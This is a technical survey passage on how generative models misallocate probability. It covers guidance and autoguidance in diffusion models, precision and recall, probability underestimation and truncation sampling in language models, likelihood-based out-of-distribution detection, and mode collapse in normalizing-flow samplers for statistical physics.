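A one-dimensional example can be solved exactly. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1, the better model is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the worse one has 1.5. A deterministic sampler that starts from very strong noise then produces a Gaussian with standard deviation

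1.1 × (1.1 / 1.5)^(w − 1).

The width is 1.00 for w = 1.31, 0.81 for w = 2 and 0.43 for w = 4. Increasing the guidance weight w first corrects the excess width and then makes the distribution too narrow. The best weight depends on p, which nobody knows for real images.

### Classifier-free guidance and autoguidance

In classifier-free guidance, the better model receives a class label or a text prompt and the worse one, usually the same network, does not. Karras and colleagues argue that the network does worse without the label because it has to cover all classes and usually only a small share of its training is done without labels. The ratio q₁/q₀ is therefore high both where the fit is good and where an image unmistakably belongs to the right class.

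On the toy trees, classifier-free guidance with w = 4 removed the outliers but also left no samples in entire branches close to the other class. Making every score vector 40% longer, a cruder way to concentrate samples, left no samples in the outer branches.

Karras and colleagues' autoguidance uses a smaller, less-trained version of the model as q₀ and gives both networks the same label. The preference for unmistakable examples then largely cancels, leaving mostly the difference in how well the two networks fit the data. With w = 3, the samples stayed close to the tree and no part of it was systematically missing.

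The image experiments used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which fits one Gaussian to a classifier's features of real images and another to its features of generated images, then measures the distance between the two, so lower is better. EDM2-S and EDM2-XXL are a small and a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

| Model and image size | No guidance | Classifier-free | Classifier-free, some noise levels only | Autoguidance |
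|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 512 pixels | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 pixels | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 1.48 | – | 1.01 |

The FID scores of 1.25 and 1.01 were records in 2024. They are slightly optimistic, because Karras and colleagues searched for the settings with the lowest FID and reported the best of three evaluations. For EDM2-S at 512 pixels, the guiding model was one size smaller than the main model and had a sixteenth of its training. Reducing only the training gave an FID of 1.51, and reducing only the size gave 2.13.

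Autoguidance has side effects too. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that colours become over-saturated once w exceeds about 2. The component of D₁ − D₀ along D₁ has 50–60% of the length of the whole difference, so part of the effect of guidance is to make the estimate larger.

### Which worse models work

Autoguidance relies on the worse model making the same kinds of error as the better one, only larger. Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging EDM2-S with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units. Dropout of 5% raised the FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and 10% raised it to 15.00. Guiding the first copy with the second brought the FID down to 2.55. Two copies with different amounts of extra input noise had FIDs of 3.96 and 9.73, and guiding the better one with the worse gave 2.56. When one copy had dropout and the other had noise, guidance did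 not help.

The experiment shows that guidance can undo damage when the guiding model has more of the same damage, though the result only matches the undamaged network. It does not show that dropout resembles the errors of a real model, and Karras and colleagues found that artificially damaged copies were useless for guiding the intact model.

Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, nevertheless tried to avoid the second model in this way, by running the same network twice at each step, once with dropout. On the toy trees it worked nearly as well as autoguidance. On ImageNet it was no better than leaving guidance out. The FID was 2.57, compared with 2.56 without guidance, and a similar distance based on DINOv2 features worsened from 68.6 to 90.1. Gu and Hou still call it a strong baseline for guidance without added overhead. They tried only fairly strong guidance, equivalent to weights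 from 2 to 4 in the formula above, so a smaller weight might have done less harm.

A different variant does work without a second model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself*, added an extra output partway through the network and trained it on the same task. This output has had less processing, so its prediction is worse and can replace the second model's. Guidance with it lowered the FID of a small ImageNet model from 30.6 to 17.4. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) instead gets the worse prediction by withholding a learned summary of the noisy image from the decoder.

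Guidance can be sensitive to the choice of guide model. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) found that in a continuous diffusion model of text, only checkpoints from before a rise in entropy during training worked as guides. Later checkpoints all failed, even though they were also weaker than the final model.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall, the measures used earlier for dynamic guidance, show whether guidance has removed bad samples, dropped good ones or both. A low FID does not distinguish these cases. Precision is the probability that a generated sample falls within the support of p, and recall is the probability that a real sample falls within the support of q.

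Suppose the data form two equal clusters and the model produces only one of them. The model's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. If the data form one cluster and the model adds a second, equally large one, the precision is 0.5 and the recall is 1. The total variation distance is 0.5 in both cases, and any other symmetric distance would be the same for both.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) shows the same ambiguity in practice. It compares two models of handwritten digits with FIDs of 32 and 29. One generated realistic digits but left some out, while the other seemed to cover all ten but generated them badly.

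The supports of image distributions are unknown, so researchers estimate them. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) converts 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into feature vectors, then draws a sphere around each real vector that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated vectors that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real vectors that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated vectors. Both measures ignore proportions, so the model from the first section that produces 70% cats instead of 50% could score 1 on both.

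Zhou and colleagues list these figures for several models trained on ImageNet at 256 pixels. DiT, SiT and LightningDiT are transformer-based diffusion or flow-matching models, and internal guidance is the method with the extra output.

| Model | Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | None | 9.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DiT | Classifier-free | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT | None | 8.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
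| SiT | Classifier-free | 2.06 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| SiT | Internal | 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| LightningDiT | None | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| LightningDiT | Internal | 1.34 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Classifier-free guidance cuts DiT's FID by a factor of four. It reduces the share of generated images outside the estimated support of the data from 33% to 17%, but it also lowers recall, raising the share of real images the model cannot produce from 33% to 43%. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that classifier-free guidance could hardly improve quality without a substantial loss of diversity. Internal guidance reduces SiT's recall less than classifier-free guidance does and does not reduce LightningDiT's, although the models with internal guidance were also trained differently.

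Karras and colleagues did not measure precision or recall for autoguidance and left this for later work. Their evidence that autoguidance preserves variety comes from the toy trees, grids of sample images and the FID.

The result can depend on how variety is measured. Dynamic guidance lowered recall on ImageNet but hardly changed coverage (0.66 and 0.67), a related measure that Triaridis and colleagues also report.

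### What guided samples follow

The guided score at each noise level is the score of a density proportional to q₁(x)^w q₀(x)^(1−w). The finished samples do not follow the density this formula gives for the noise-free models, because the result depends on whether noise is added before or after the densities are raised to a power. In the one-dimensional example with w = 2, that density has a standard deviation of 0.91, while the samples have a standard deviation of 0.81.

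Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the missing factor for deterministic sampling. The density above has to be multiplied by

exp( −½ w(w − 1) ∫ g(t)² ‖∇ log q₁ − ∇ log q₀‖² dt )

and rescaled to a total of one. The integral runs along the path that leads to the sample, and g(t)² is the rate at which the noising process adds variance. Paths through regions where the two scores disagree strongly thus end in fewer samples. In the one-dimensional example, the factor accounts exactly for the difference between 0.91 and 0.81.

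Strong guidance can also push samples outside the support of the data. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) studies two classes on separate intervals of a line. With exact scores and a large guidance weight, a sample typically overshoots its class, comes back and ends near the edge farthest from the other class. According to the abstract, if the score has any error, sufficiently strong guidance leads to samples outside the support.

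The theorem itself is narrower, showing only that for any permitted size of error, there are some data and some wrong scores for which this happens. In the proof, the classes are uniform on [1, 2] and [−2, −1], and the scores are wrong only beyond a point in the far tail, where the sample gets stuck. With the proof's constants, the weight would have to exceed e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷, for that point to lie outside the data. These constants are loose, but the theorem gives no practical limit for the weights of 1 to 4 that people use.

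Theory for higher dimensions is more favourable to guidance. According to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), samples crowd at the edge only in "surface" classes, and two classes on a line are both surface classes. Jiang and Ma summarise *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) as showing that guided sampling recovers the correct class distribution as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. However, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) gives a toy example in which a guidance weight of 5 was enough to move some samples into regions of low probability under the data distribution.

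Even with exact scores, the inward pull of guidance depends on the worse model being wider than the better one. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a case in which q₁ has two clusters, at −3 and 3, and q₀ is a single Gaussian at 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. Because q₀ is too high in the gap between the clusters, the ratio q₁/q₀ pushes samples outward and keeps pushing them past the clusters. With w = 3, the paper's formula puts half of the samples more than 8.1 from the centre, five standard deviations beyond the clusters. This q₀ is not a typical weak model, since a Gaussian fitted to q₁ by maximum likelihood would have a standard deviation of 3.2.

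### Likelihoods of guided samples

Guided samples therefore follow neither p nor q₁, and a likelihood computed from q₁ does not indicate how often the sampler produces them. In the one-dimensional example, 4.6% of q₁'s mass lies more than 2.2 from the centre, but only 0.6% of the guided samples do when w = 2.

The mismatch grows with dimension. If the same widths applied to each of 3,072 independent dimensions, the guided samples would average about 710 nats higher in log-likelihood under q₁ than the model's unguided samples, whose log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only 39 nats. A typicality test based on q₁ would flag almost every guided sample as an outlier, while a plain likelihood threshold would accept almost all of them.

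A high likelihood under q₁ also does not imply high quality. Karczewski and colleagues biased the sampler towards high density and got blurry images and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood. They conclude that good samplers avoid both the highest and the lowest densities. This is consistent with the bias towards simple images that underlies the likelihood paradox.

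Karczewski and colleagues also derived a formula that tracks the log-density of one model along a path generated by another. Applied to guidance, it gives the exact log-density of a guided sample under the unguided model, log q₁. With a deterministic sampler, one can instead compute the density of the guided samples themselves by treating the guided sampler as its own flow and adding up how much its velocities expand or contract volume along the path.

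## Language models tested on a language with known probabilities

An autoregressive language model gives an exact probability to any text, but for natural text nobody knows the true probability to compare it with. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A sequence of ten tokens, each with probability 1/20, has a probability of 20⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. Perplexity, the usual summary, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so here it is 20.

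A sentence's true probability cannot be found by counting how often it occurs, because most sentences of more than a few words have never occurred before. Perplexity on held-out text can be computed without the true probabilities, but it is an average, so it does not show which sentences the model gives the wrong probability.

### An artificial language

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using one language model's distribution as the true distribution for testing others. They trained GPT-2 medium, a 2019 transformer architecture, on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated the resulting model's distribution as p. One sentence sampled from it, "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis", has a true probability of about 10⁻¹⁸.

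They then trained new networks from scratch on a million sentences from this language and scored 500,000 further sentences under both p and q. The new networks were GPT-2 models and an LSTM, an older type that reads text one token at a time. The error for a sentence is log q(x) − log p(x), so a negative error means the model underestimates the sentence's probability.

All the models underestimated the probability of most sentences, and the rarer a sentence was, the worse the underestimate. Some underestimation on average is inevitable, because the average of log p − log q over samples from p is the forward KL divergence, which is never negative. The increase with rarity is more informative. Rare sentences are often long, so small errors per token add up, but the errors on long sentences were larger than this accumulation alone would produce.

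The paper shows the size of the errors only in plots, but its perplexities on new sentences from the language give a rough idea.

| Model | 1 million sentences | 30 million sentences | Pretrained on real text, then 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.5 | 35.0 | – |
| GPT-2 small | 26.7 | – | 21.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 25.4 | 21.6 | 20.9 |
| GPT-2 large | – | 21.3 | 20.9 |

No model can predict the language better on average than p itself, so the perplexity of p should be at most about 20.9. The log-probabilities from GPT-2 medium trained on a million sentences are therefore too low by at least 0.2 nats per token on average. Over a 20-token sentence, that gap lowers the probability by a factor of about 50. The corresponding factor is about 70,000 for the LSTM and about 2 for GPT-2 medium trained on 30 million sentences.

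More data therefore helped a great deal, but the improvement levelled off before the underestimation disappeared. Model size made less difference. On its training sentences, GPT-2 medium's error fell to about zero by the fifth pass, for both rare and common sentences, so the underestimation affects sentences the model has not seen.

### Where the missing probability went

The balance identity implies that some other sequences have too much probability. LeBrun and colleagues did not find them among the most probable sentences. They then made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. They scored the resulting 15 million sequences with the GPT-2 medium model trained on 30 million sentences. The model's probability estimates were about right after a few edits and too high after more. The model also overestimated the probability of most strings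 of random tokens.

This shows what kind of sequence the model overestimates, but not how much of the missing mass such sequences hold. There are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens in this vocabulary. If p gave each string a probability of 10⁻⁷⁰ and q gave each 10⁻⁶⁰, the model would overestimate every one by a factor of ten billion, yet together they would hold less than a trillionth of its mass. Sampling from q and scoring the samples under p would show where the excess mass is, but the paper does not report such a test.

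The network that serves as p gives every string some probability, even the damaged sentences, so "ill-formed" here means very improbable rather than strictly outside the language.

The models did worse on versions of the language with lower entropy, where p concentrates on fewer sentences. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that neural language models spread probability too evenly. They add that real language probably has more structure than their artificial one and so could be harder to learn.

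### Evidence from newer models

The largest model in those experiments has fewer than a billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions, so the size of the errors does not apply to current models. Later work suggests that even the direction of the excess can depend on how a model is trained.

In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) trained a small network on a language of 2,048 tokens in which each token depends only on the one before. Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. A rare token's predicted probability gets one large push upwards when the token appears and many small pushes downwards while it is absent. The running average is highest just after the token appears, so the division weakens the upward push the most.

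The network gave rare tokens about a fifteenth of their true frequency when the running average covered about 20 steps, but the bias almost vanished when it covered about 1,000. The biased network gave common tokens about 4% too much probability, so in this case at least some of the probability missing from rare tokens went to common ones. Kar notes that large models train on millions of tokens per step, which should confine the problem to extremely rare tokens, and leaves open whether it is measurable there.

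For natural text, one can compare the average entropy of the text a model generates with its average log loss on human text, since the two would be equal if q equaled p. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) made this comparison in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* for models with up to 72 billion parameters. In models without instruction tuning, the entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

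Larger models were hardly better on encyclopedia articles and stories. The trend implies that reducing the gap tenfold would take roughly a ten-billion-fold increase in scale. For code, the newer model families would need about a 700-fold increase. A simple model of how often rare items occur predicts this difference. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of producing an item seen only once in m training examples falls as m^(1/α − 1). This probability barely falls for text, where α is close to 1, but falls faster for code, where α is about 1.5.

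Instruction tuning raised the models' loss on human text and lowered their entropy, by too much in the largest models. A chat model's entropy may therefore be too low even if its base model's was too high. The comparison does not cover current models, as the newest it included were from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

### A small leak at every token

A tiny error per token can matter in a long text because the model has many chances to make it. Suppose that at each token the model has a 0.1% chance of choosing something that could not occur in the language. The chance of at least one such choice in 100 tokens is

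1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

and in 1,000 tokens it is 63%. The forward KL divergence rises by only 0.001 nats per token, which would change a perplexity of 21.60 to 21.62.

Kar's experiment makes such a leak measurable, because half of the network's vocabulary never occurs in the data. Plain gradient descent with momentum gave the best fit to the true distribution, yet the average log-probability of an unused token was −13.5. With 2,048 unused tokens, at least 0.28% of the probability mass falls on them at each step. At that rate, a text of 100 tokens has about a 25% chance of containing an impossible one. Under the biased version of Adam, which gave a worse overall fit, the average was −27.4 and the leak was probably a few billionths.

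The calculation assumes that the chance of a bad token stays constant, but one bad token can make the next more likely. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) show this in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* with a model that predicts each word by counting which words followed the previous four, and adds a small uniform probability to allow for unseen words. Once the model picks an unseen word, it has no counts for the new context, and the text turns into nonsense. Neural networks may recover because they can generalize to new contexts.

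### Cutting off the tail

The standard fix is to exclude unlikely tokens during sampling and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling to remove an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability.

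A third rule, from Hewitt and colleagues, drops every token below a fixed probability, such as 0.0003. If a leak of 0.1% is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, each gets 0.00000002, so the rule removes the whole leak. It also removes every suitable word with a probability below 0.0003.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a high enough floor removes every impossible token. If the model's probability q is never more than 5% below the true probability p for any token, the possible tokens keep at least 95% of the total, which leaves at most 0.05 for an impossible one. A floor of 0.05 would therefore remove every impossible token, but it would also remove most of the vocabulary in most contexts. Kar's network gives rare tokens a fifteenth of their true frequency, so the floor that guarantees this would be 0.93. The low floors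 that people use work because the excess probability is usually spread over many tokens, which the theorem does not assume.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and counted how often such rules would exclude the writer's next token.

| Rule | Model probability removed | Human tokens forbidden |
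|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, 90% | 8% | 8.8% |
| Nucleus, 95% | 4% | 4.7% |
| Floor of 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |

If tokens forbidden by the 90% nucleus rule occurred independently, a human-written passage of 100 tokens would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing none. They may cluster, which would raise the chance.

The two columns nearly match. People choose tokens from the tail slightly more often than the models predict. If the tail consisted mostly of errors, people would choose them much less often than predicted. The models therefore give the tail about the right total probability, at least after human-written text. If they give unsuitable tokens in the tail too much probability, they must give suitable ones there too little. LeBrun and colleagues found this pattern for whole sentences. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution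 that this average agreement does not prove that the models are well calibrated.

A cut-off cannot separate valid tokens from invalid ones when they are mixed together in the model's ranking. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) had another language model judge which next tokens could lead to a valid answer, and found that valid and invalid tokens alternated far down the ranking. When they required 80% of the permitted tokens to be valid, even the best cut-offs excluded most valid continuations, and larger models were not reliably better. These losses multiply from token to token, so truncation, like guidance, increases precision but reduces recall.

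Cut-off rules can fail even when the model ranks tokens correctly. When asked to name a random US state, one model ranked all the valid tokens first, so a cut-off set to the number of valid tokens worked perfectly. The standard rules failed because they only estimate that number.

### Errors in classification and errors in generation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model whose probabilities fail to separate valid from invalid text must also generate invalid text, under certain conditions. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and assume that the training data contain no errors. A classifier accepts a text x if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong texts. Its test set is half genuine text from p and half wrong texts picked uniformly at random. If m is the share it misclassifies,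 then

q(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p and q give to the accepted texts.

The proof bounds the two shares that add up to 2m, which are the share of wrong texts that the classifier accepts and the share of genuine text that it rejects. Every accepted wrong text has a q above 1/|E|, so the first share is at most the mass that q puts on accepted wrong texts. The second share is at most δ more than the mass that q puts on everything rejected. Rejected valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to that mass, and rejected wrong texts contribute the rest.

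Training tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss simply by rescaling the probabilities of the accepted texts.

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Then m is ½ and δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the true error rate of 364/365.

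Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model straight from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but then it no longer matches the distribution of its training data.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, in which putting 1% of the mass on 10,000 false inputs ruined a detector. That example had a million genuine inputs, so |V|/|E| is 100 and the bound is below zero. The bound is useful only when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays. The theorem also holds in one direction only, since a model can classify perfectly and still put 0.1% of its mass on wrong texts, if that mass is spread over so many of them that each stays below the threshold.

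### Likelihood as a score for unfamiliar text

Likelihood gives uneven results as an OOD score for text. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests it with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a large mixed collection of text. The AUROC was 0.99 for tweets, 0.90 for texts about Covid, 0.86 for clinical text and 0.65 for posts from the forum 4chan. For a set of reports it was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The paper's own method, which uses the network's internal features, raised the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.87.

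Ordinary sentences with rare words also get a low likelihood. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) varies how common the words in grammatical sentences are. The log-probability per word fell steadily in every model as the words became rarer, with an average drop of 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. A likelihood threshold would therefore flag some well-formed sentences only because they contain rare words.

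A likelihood ratio can cancel part of this effect. Zhang (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compares a text's likelihood under a model fine-tuned on the familiar data with its likelihood under the same model before fine-tuning. A rare word lowers both, so the ratio depends more on what the fine-tuning changed. The original model is the background model, and its broad training data make it a plausible stand-in for many kinds of outlier.

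For text written by other language models, the likelihood ranking can reverse, as it does for house numbers. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and similar models assign higher likelihood to machine-written text than to human text, so its detectors treat high likelihood as a sign that a machine wrote the text. Truncated sampling is one likely reason, since it removes the improbable words that human writers regularly use.

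## Flows as samplers in physics

For photographs and ordinary text, nobody knows the true distribution p. In statistical physics, a formula gives it up to a single constant. At a fixed temperature, an arrangement x of atoms has the probability density

p(x) = e^(−u(x)) / Z,

known as the Boltzmann distribution. Here u is the energy divided by the temperature, in suitable units, and Z makes the total equal to one. A computer can easily work out u for a given arrangement, but Z is an integral over all possible arrangements and is usually out of reach.

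The formula alone does not produce samples. Standard simulations move the atoms in small steps and can stay in one mode for an entire run, because reaching another mode requires passing through very improbable arrangements. A normalizing flow draws each sample independently, so consecutive samples can come from different modes. Physicists call a flow used this way a Boltzmann generator, after a 2019 method by Noé and colleagues.

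### Importance weights and effective sample size

Because a flow's density q is computable too, one can measure its error at every sample, up to the constant Z, and partly correct for it. Each sample gets an importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), so it counts double where q is half as high as it should be. To estimate the average of a quantity O under p, one draws N samples from q and computes

Σ w(xᵢ) O(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

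The unknown Z appears in both sums and cancels. *Coarse-Grained Boltzmann Generators* (2026) notes that this estimate converges to the right answer if q overlaps enough with p.

The more uneven the weights, the less precise the estimate. The usual measure is the effective sample size, here as a share of N:

(Σ wᵢ)² / (N Σ wᵢ²).

The effective sample size indicates roughly how many independent samples from p would give an equally precise estimate, as *Scalable Boltzmann Generators for equilibrium sampling of large-scale materials* (2025) explains. If q is nonzero wherever p is, the effective sample size divided by N approaches 1 / ∫ (p²/q) dx as N grows.

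Suppose p has two equal modes with nothing between them, and a flow puts 45% of its mass in each mode and 10% in the gap. Samples in the gap get weight zero, and all others get 0.5/0.45 = 1.11. The effective sample size is 90% of the number drawn, the same as if the samples in the gap had been discarded.

If the flow leaves the gap empty but gives one mode 99% of its mass and the other 1%, the weights are about 0.5 and 50. The effective sample size is then 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 4% of the number drawn. The estimates still converge to the right values, but reaching a given accuracy takes about 25 times as many samples as it would with independent draws from p.

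If the flow puts no mass on the second mode, every sample has the same weight, so the measured effective sample size is 100% even though no weighting can recover the missing half. When p is known, missing mass therefore biases the estimates rather than just wasting samples, as excess mass does.

A flow rarely gives a mode exactly zero probability, but a tiny probability has the same effect. If the second mode gets one millionth of the mass, 10,000 samples have a 99% chance of containing none from it, and the effective sample size again looks perfect. If one sample does come from that mode, its weight is a million times that of the others, and the effective sample size drops to about one.

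The same asymmetry applies to the tails of a single mode. If p is a Gaussian, a q twice as wide gives an effective sample size of 66%, while a q half as wide gives weights with infinite variance. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) reports trouble with undersampled tails even after its methods had solved mode collapse, and the problem was not obvious from the flow's own samples.

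Excess width also lowers the effective sample size, and the loss grows with dimension. If q is 10% too wide in each of 60 independent dimensions, the effective sample size is 40% of the number of samples drawn. In 512 dimensions, it is 0.04%.

### How reverse KL training loses modes

Without samples from p, one can still train a flow by minimizing the reverse KL divergence, which equals

E_q[ log q(x) + u(x) ] + log Z.

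The last term does not depend on the flow, and the rest needs only the flow's own samples and their energies. But a mode that the flow never visits contributes no samples, so training does not move the flow towards it, a failure known as mode collapse.

A flow's limited ability to stretch space can make its reverse divergence lower when it collapses than when it covers both clusters. For the clusters at −1 and 1, a flow that weights both equally and stretches distances by at most a factor of 10 leaves at least 5.6% of its mass in the gap. Even with a perfect fit elsewhere, its reverse divergence is about 1.0 nats, compared with 0.69 for dropping a cluster. With a maximum factor of 100, the divergence from covering both clusters is only 0.09 nats.

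Diffusion models trained from the energy alone collapse too. According to *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025), a model that finds only a few modes early in training tends to reinforce them. A common remedy is annealing, which *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes as training along a path of intermediate distributions so that the flow can find the modes gradually. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching* (2025) notes that the original Boltzmann generator added a forward KL term computed on a small set of samples from p.

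### Mode collapse in a lattice field theory

Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and mitigating mode-collapse for flow-based sampling of lattice field theories*, measured how much of the true distribution a collapsed flow misses. Lattice field theory replaces continuous space and time with a grid and assigns a field value to each grid point. The density of a configuration, the set of values at all grid points, is e^(−S)/Z, where the action S takes the place of u.

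Their example is a two-dimensional theory called φ⁴, in which reversing the sign of every field value leaves the action unchanged. A parameter κ sets how strongly neighbouring values tend to have the same sign. When κ is above about 0.275, the distribution splits into two equally likely modes, one mostly positive and one mostly negative. At κ = 0.5, the flows behaved as follows.

| Training | 16 × 8 grid | 64 × 8 grid |
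|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Loses one mode | Misses most of p |
| Reverse KL, sign symmetry built in | Covers both modes | Misses most of p |
| Forward KL | Covers both modes | Covers both modes |

Building in the symmetry helps only if the flow can fit one mode well, and on the larger grid it could not.

The proposed measure, w̄, is the share of p's mass that the flow effectively reaches. Nicoli and colleagues estimate it by multiplying two averages:

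(average of q/e^(−S) over samples from p) × (average of e^(−S)/q over samples from q).

The first average estimates 1/Z. The second estimates Z if the flow covers the whole distribution, but only Z/2 if it misses half, so the product is then ½. On the small grid, the reverse KL flow without the symmetry had a w̄ of around 0.5 for κ between 0.4 and 0.7. On the large grid, w̄ fell quickly towards zero for reverse KL flows but fell much less for forward KL flows.

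The measure needs reliable samples from p. If these come from a simulation stuck in the same mode as the flow, the first average is 2/Z, the second is Z/2, and their product is 1, even though the flow misses part of p.

Missing mass also limits how wrong an answer can be. For a quantity whose absolute value never exceeds M, the bias is at most M(1 − w̄). (The published formula has w̄ in place of 1 − w̄, but the paper's own derivation gives the missing mass.)

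This bound assumes that the weights are computed with the correct Z. When Z cancels between two sums, as in the estimator above, the bias is 1 − w̄ times the difference between the average of O over the part of p that the flow reaches and its average over the part it misses. Suppose O is 1 in the positive mode and −1 in the negative one, so its true average is 0. If the flow reaches only the positive mode, the estimate is 0.5 with the correct Z, an error equal to the bound, and 1 when Z cancels.

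When a quantity O has no maximum, Nicoli and colleagues bound the bias by dividing the configurations into slices by their action, multiplying the missing mass in each slice by the largest value of O there, and adding up the results. In their worked example, p is proportional to e^(−φ²), O is φ³, and the flow covers only positive φ. The bound is 0.73. The paper gives the bias as 0.5, but the integral comes to 0.28 with the correct Z and 0.56 without it, so the bound holds in both cases.

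Forward KL training avoided the collapse but used 50 million configurations from a conventional simulation. With those configurations, one can usually compute averages directly, without a flow. Nicoli and colleagues point to an exception, the free energy F = −T log Z, where T is the temperature. A conventional simulation obtains it by adding up small differences from κ = 0 to the target, with a separate run for each step, whereas a flow needs samples only at the target.

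The flow also gives two estimates of F, one from its own samples and one from samples of p. The first is too high if the flow misses part of p, and the second is too low if the flow has mass that the samples of p don't reach, so a gap between the two indicates a mismatch. Using the flow may not reduce the amount of simulation, however. Training it took 50 million configurations, while the conventional method needs 25 million to reach κ = 0.5, at 500,000 for each step of 0.01 in κ. But the flow's estimates had errors several orders of magnitude smaller.

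### High effective sample sizes with modes missing

Forward KL training protects against collapse only if its training samples include every mode. In *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested forward KL training on the flow's own samples, which they reweighted and moved a little with a short random walk at each training step. On a two-dimensional target with four modes, a flow trained this way reached an effective sample size of 0.978 while covering only two of the modes.

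They also tested an objective from *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap* (FAB; Midgley, Stimper and colleagues, 2022). FAB minimizes ∫ (p²/q) dx, the inverse of the effective sample size. It draws training points from a density proportional to p²/q, which is highest where the flow's density q is too low relative to p. In the example with 99% and 1%, about 99% of these points should come from the underweighted mode. But FAB generates them by moving the flow's own samples through a series of intermediate distributions, so it can still miss a distant mode.

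The next table shows results from three training runs per method on a 6 × 6 grid of the φ⁴ theory. A slight tilt gives the smaller of the two modes a probability of 0.1256, according to a long reference simulation.

| Training | Effective sample size | Estimated probability of the smaller mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.84–0.87 | 0 or 1 |
| Forward KL with a ratio penalty | 0.97–0.98 | 0 or 1 |
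| FAB, without its store of past samples | 0.93 | 0 |
| KLXX | 0.95–0.96 | 0.127–0.128 |

The method with the highest effective sample size lost a mode in every run. Across this grid and a larger one, the first three methods collapsed onto one mode in all 18 runs, and in three of those runs it was the less probable mode. The result for FAB may not apply to the original version, which reuses past samples to stabilize training.

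Feng and colleagues' method, KLXX, adds a penalty and a separate search for modes to forward KL. The penalty applies to differences in log(p/q) between pairs of points. These differences do not involve Z and are all zero when q equals p. The search scatters points widely, moves each one downhill in energy and then lets it wander briefly around the minimum. The resulting flows left a little mass between the modes, and the weights removed almost all of it, as in the example with 10% in the gap. On the larger grid, KLXX slightly overestimated the smaller mode, at 0.129 to 0.132 instead of 0.1265.

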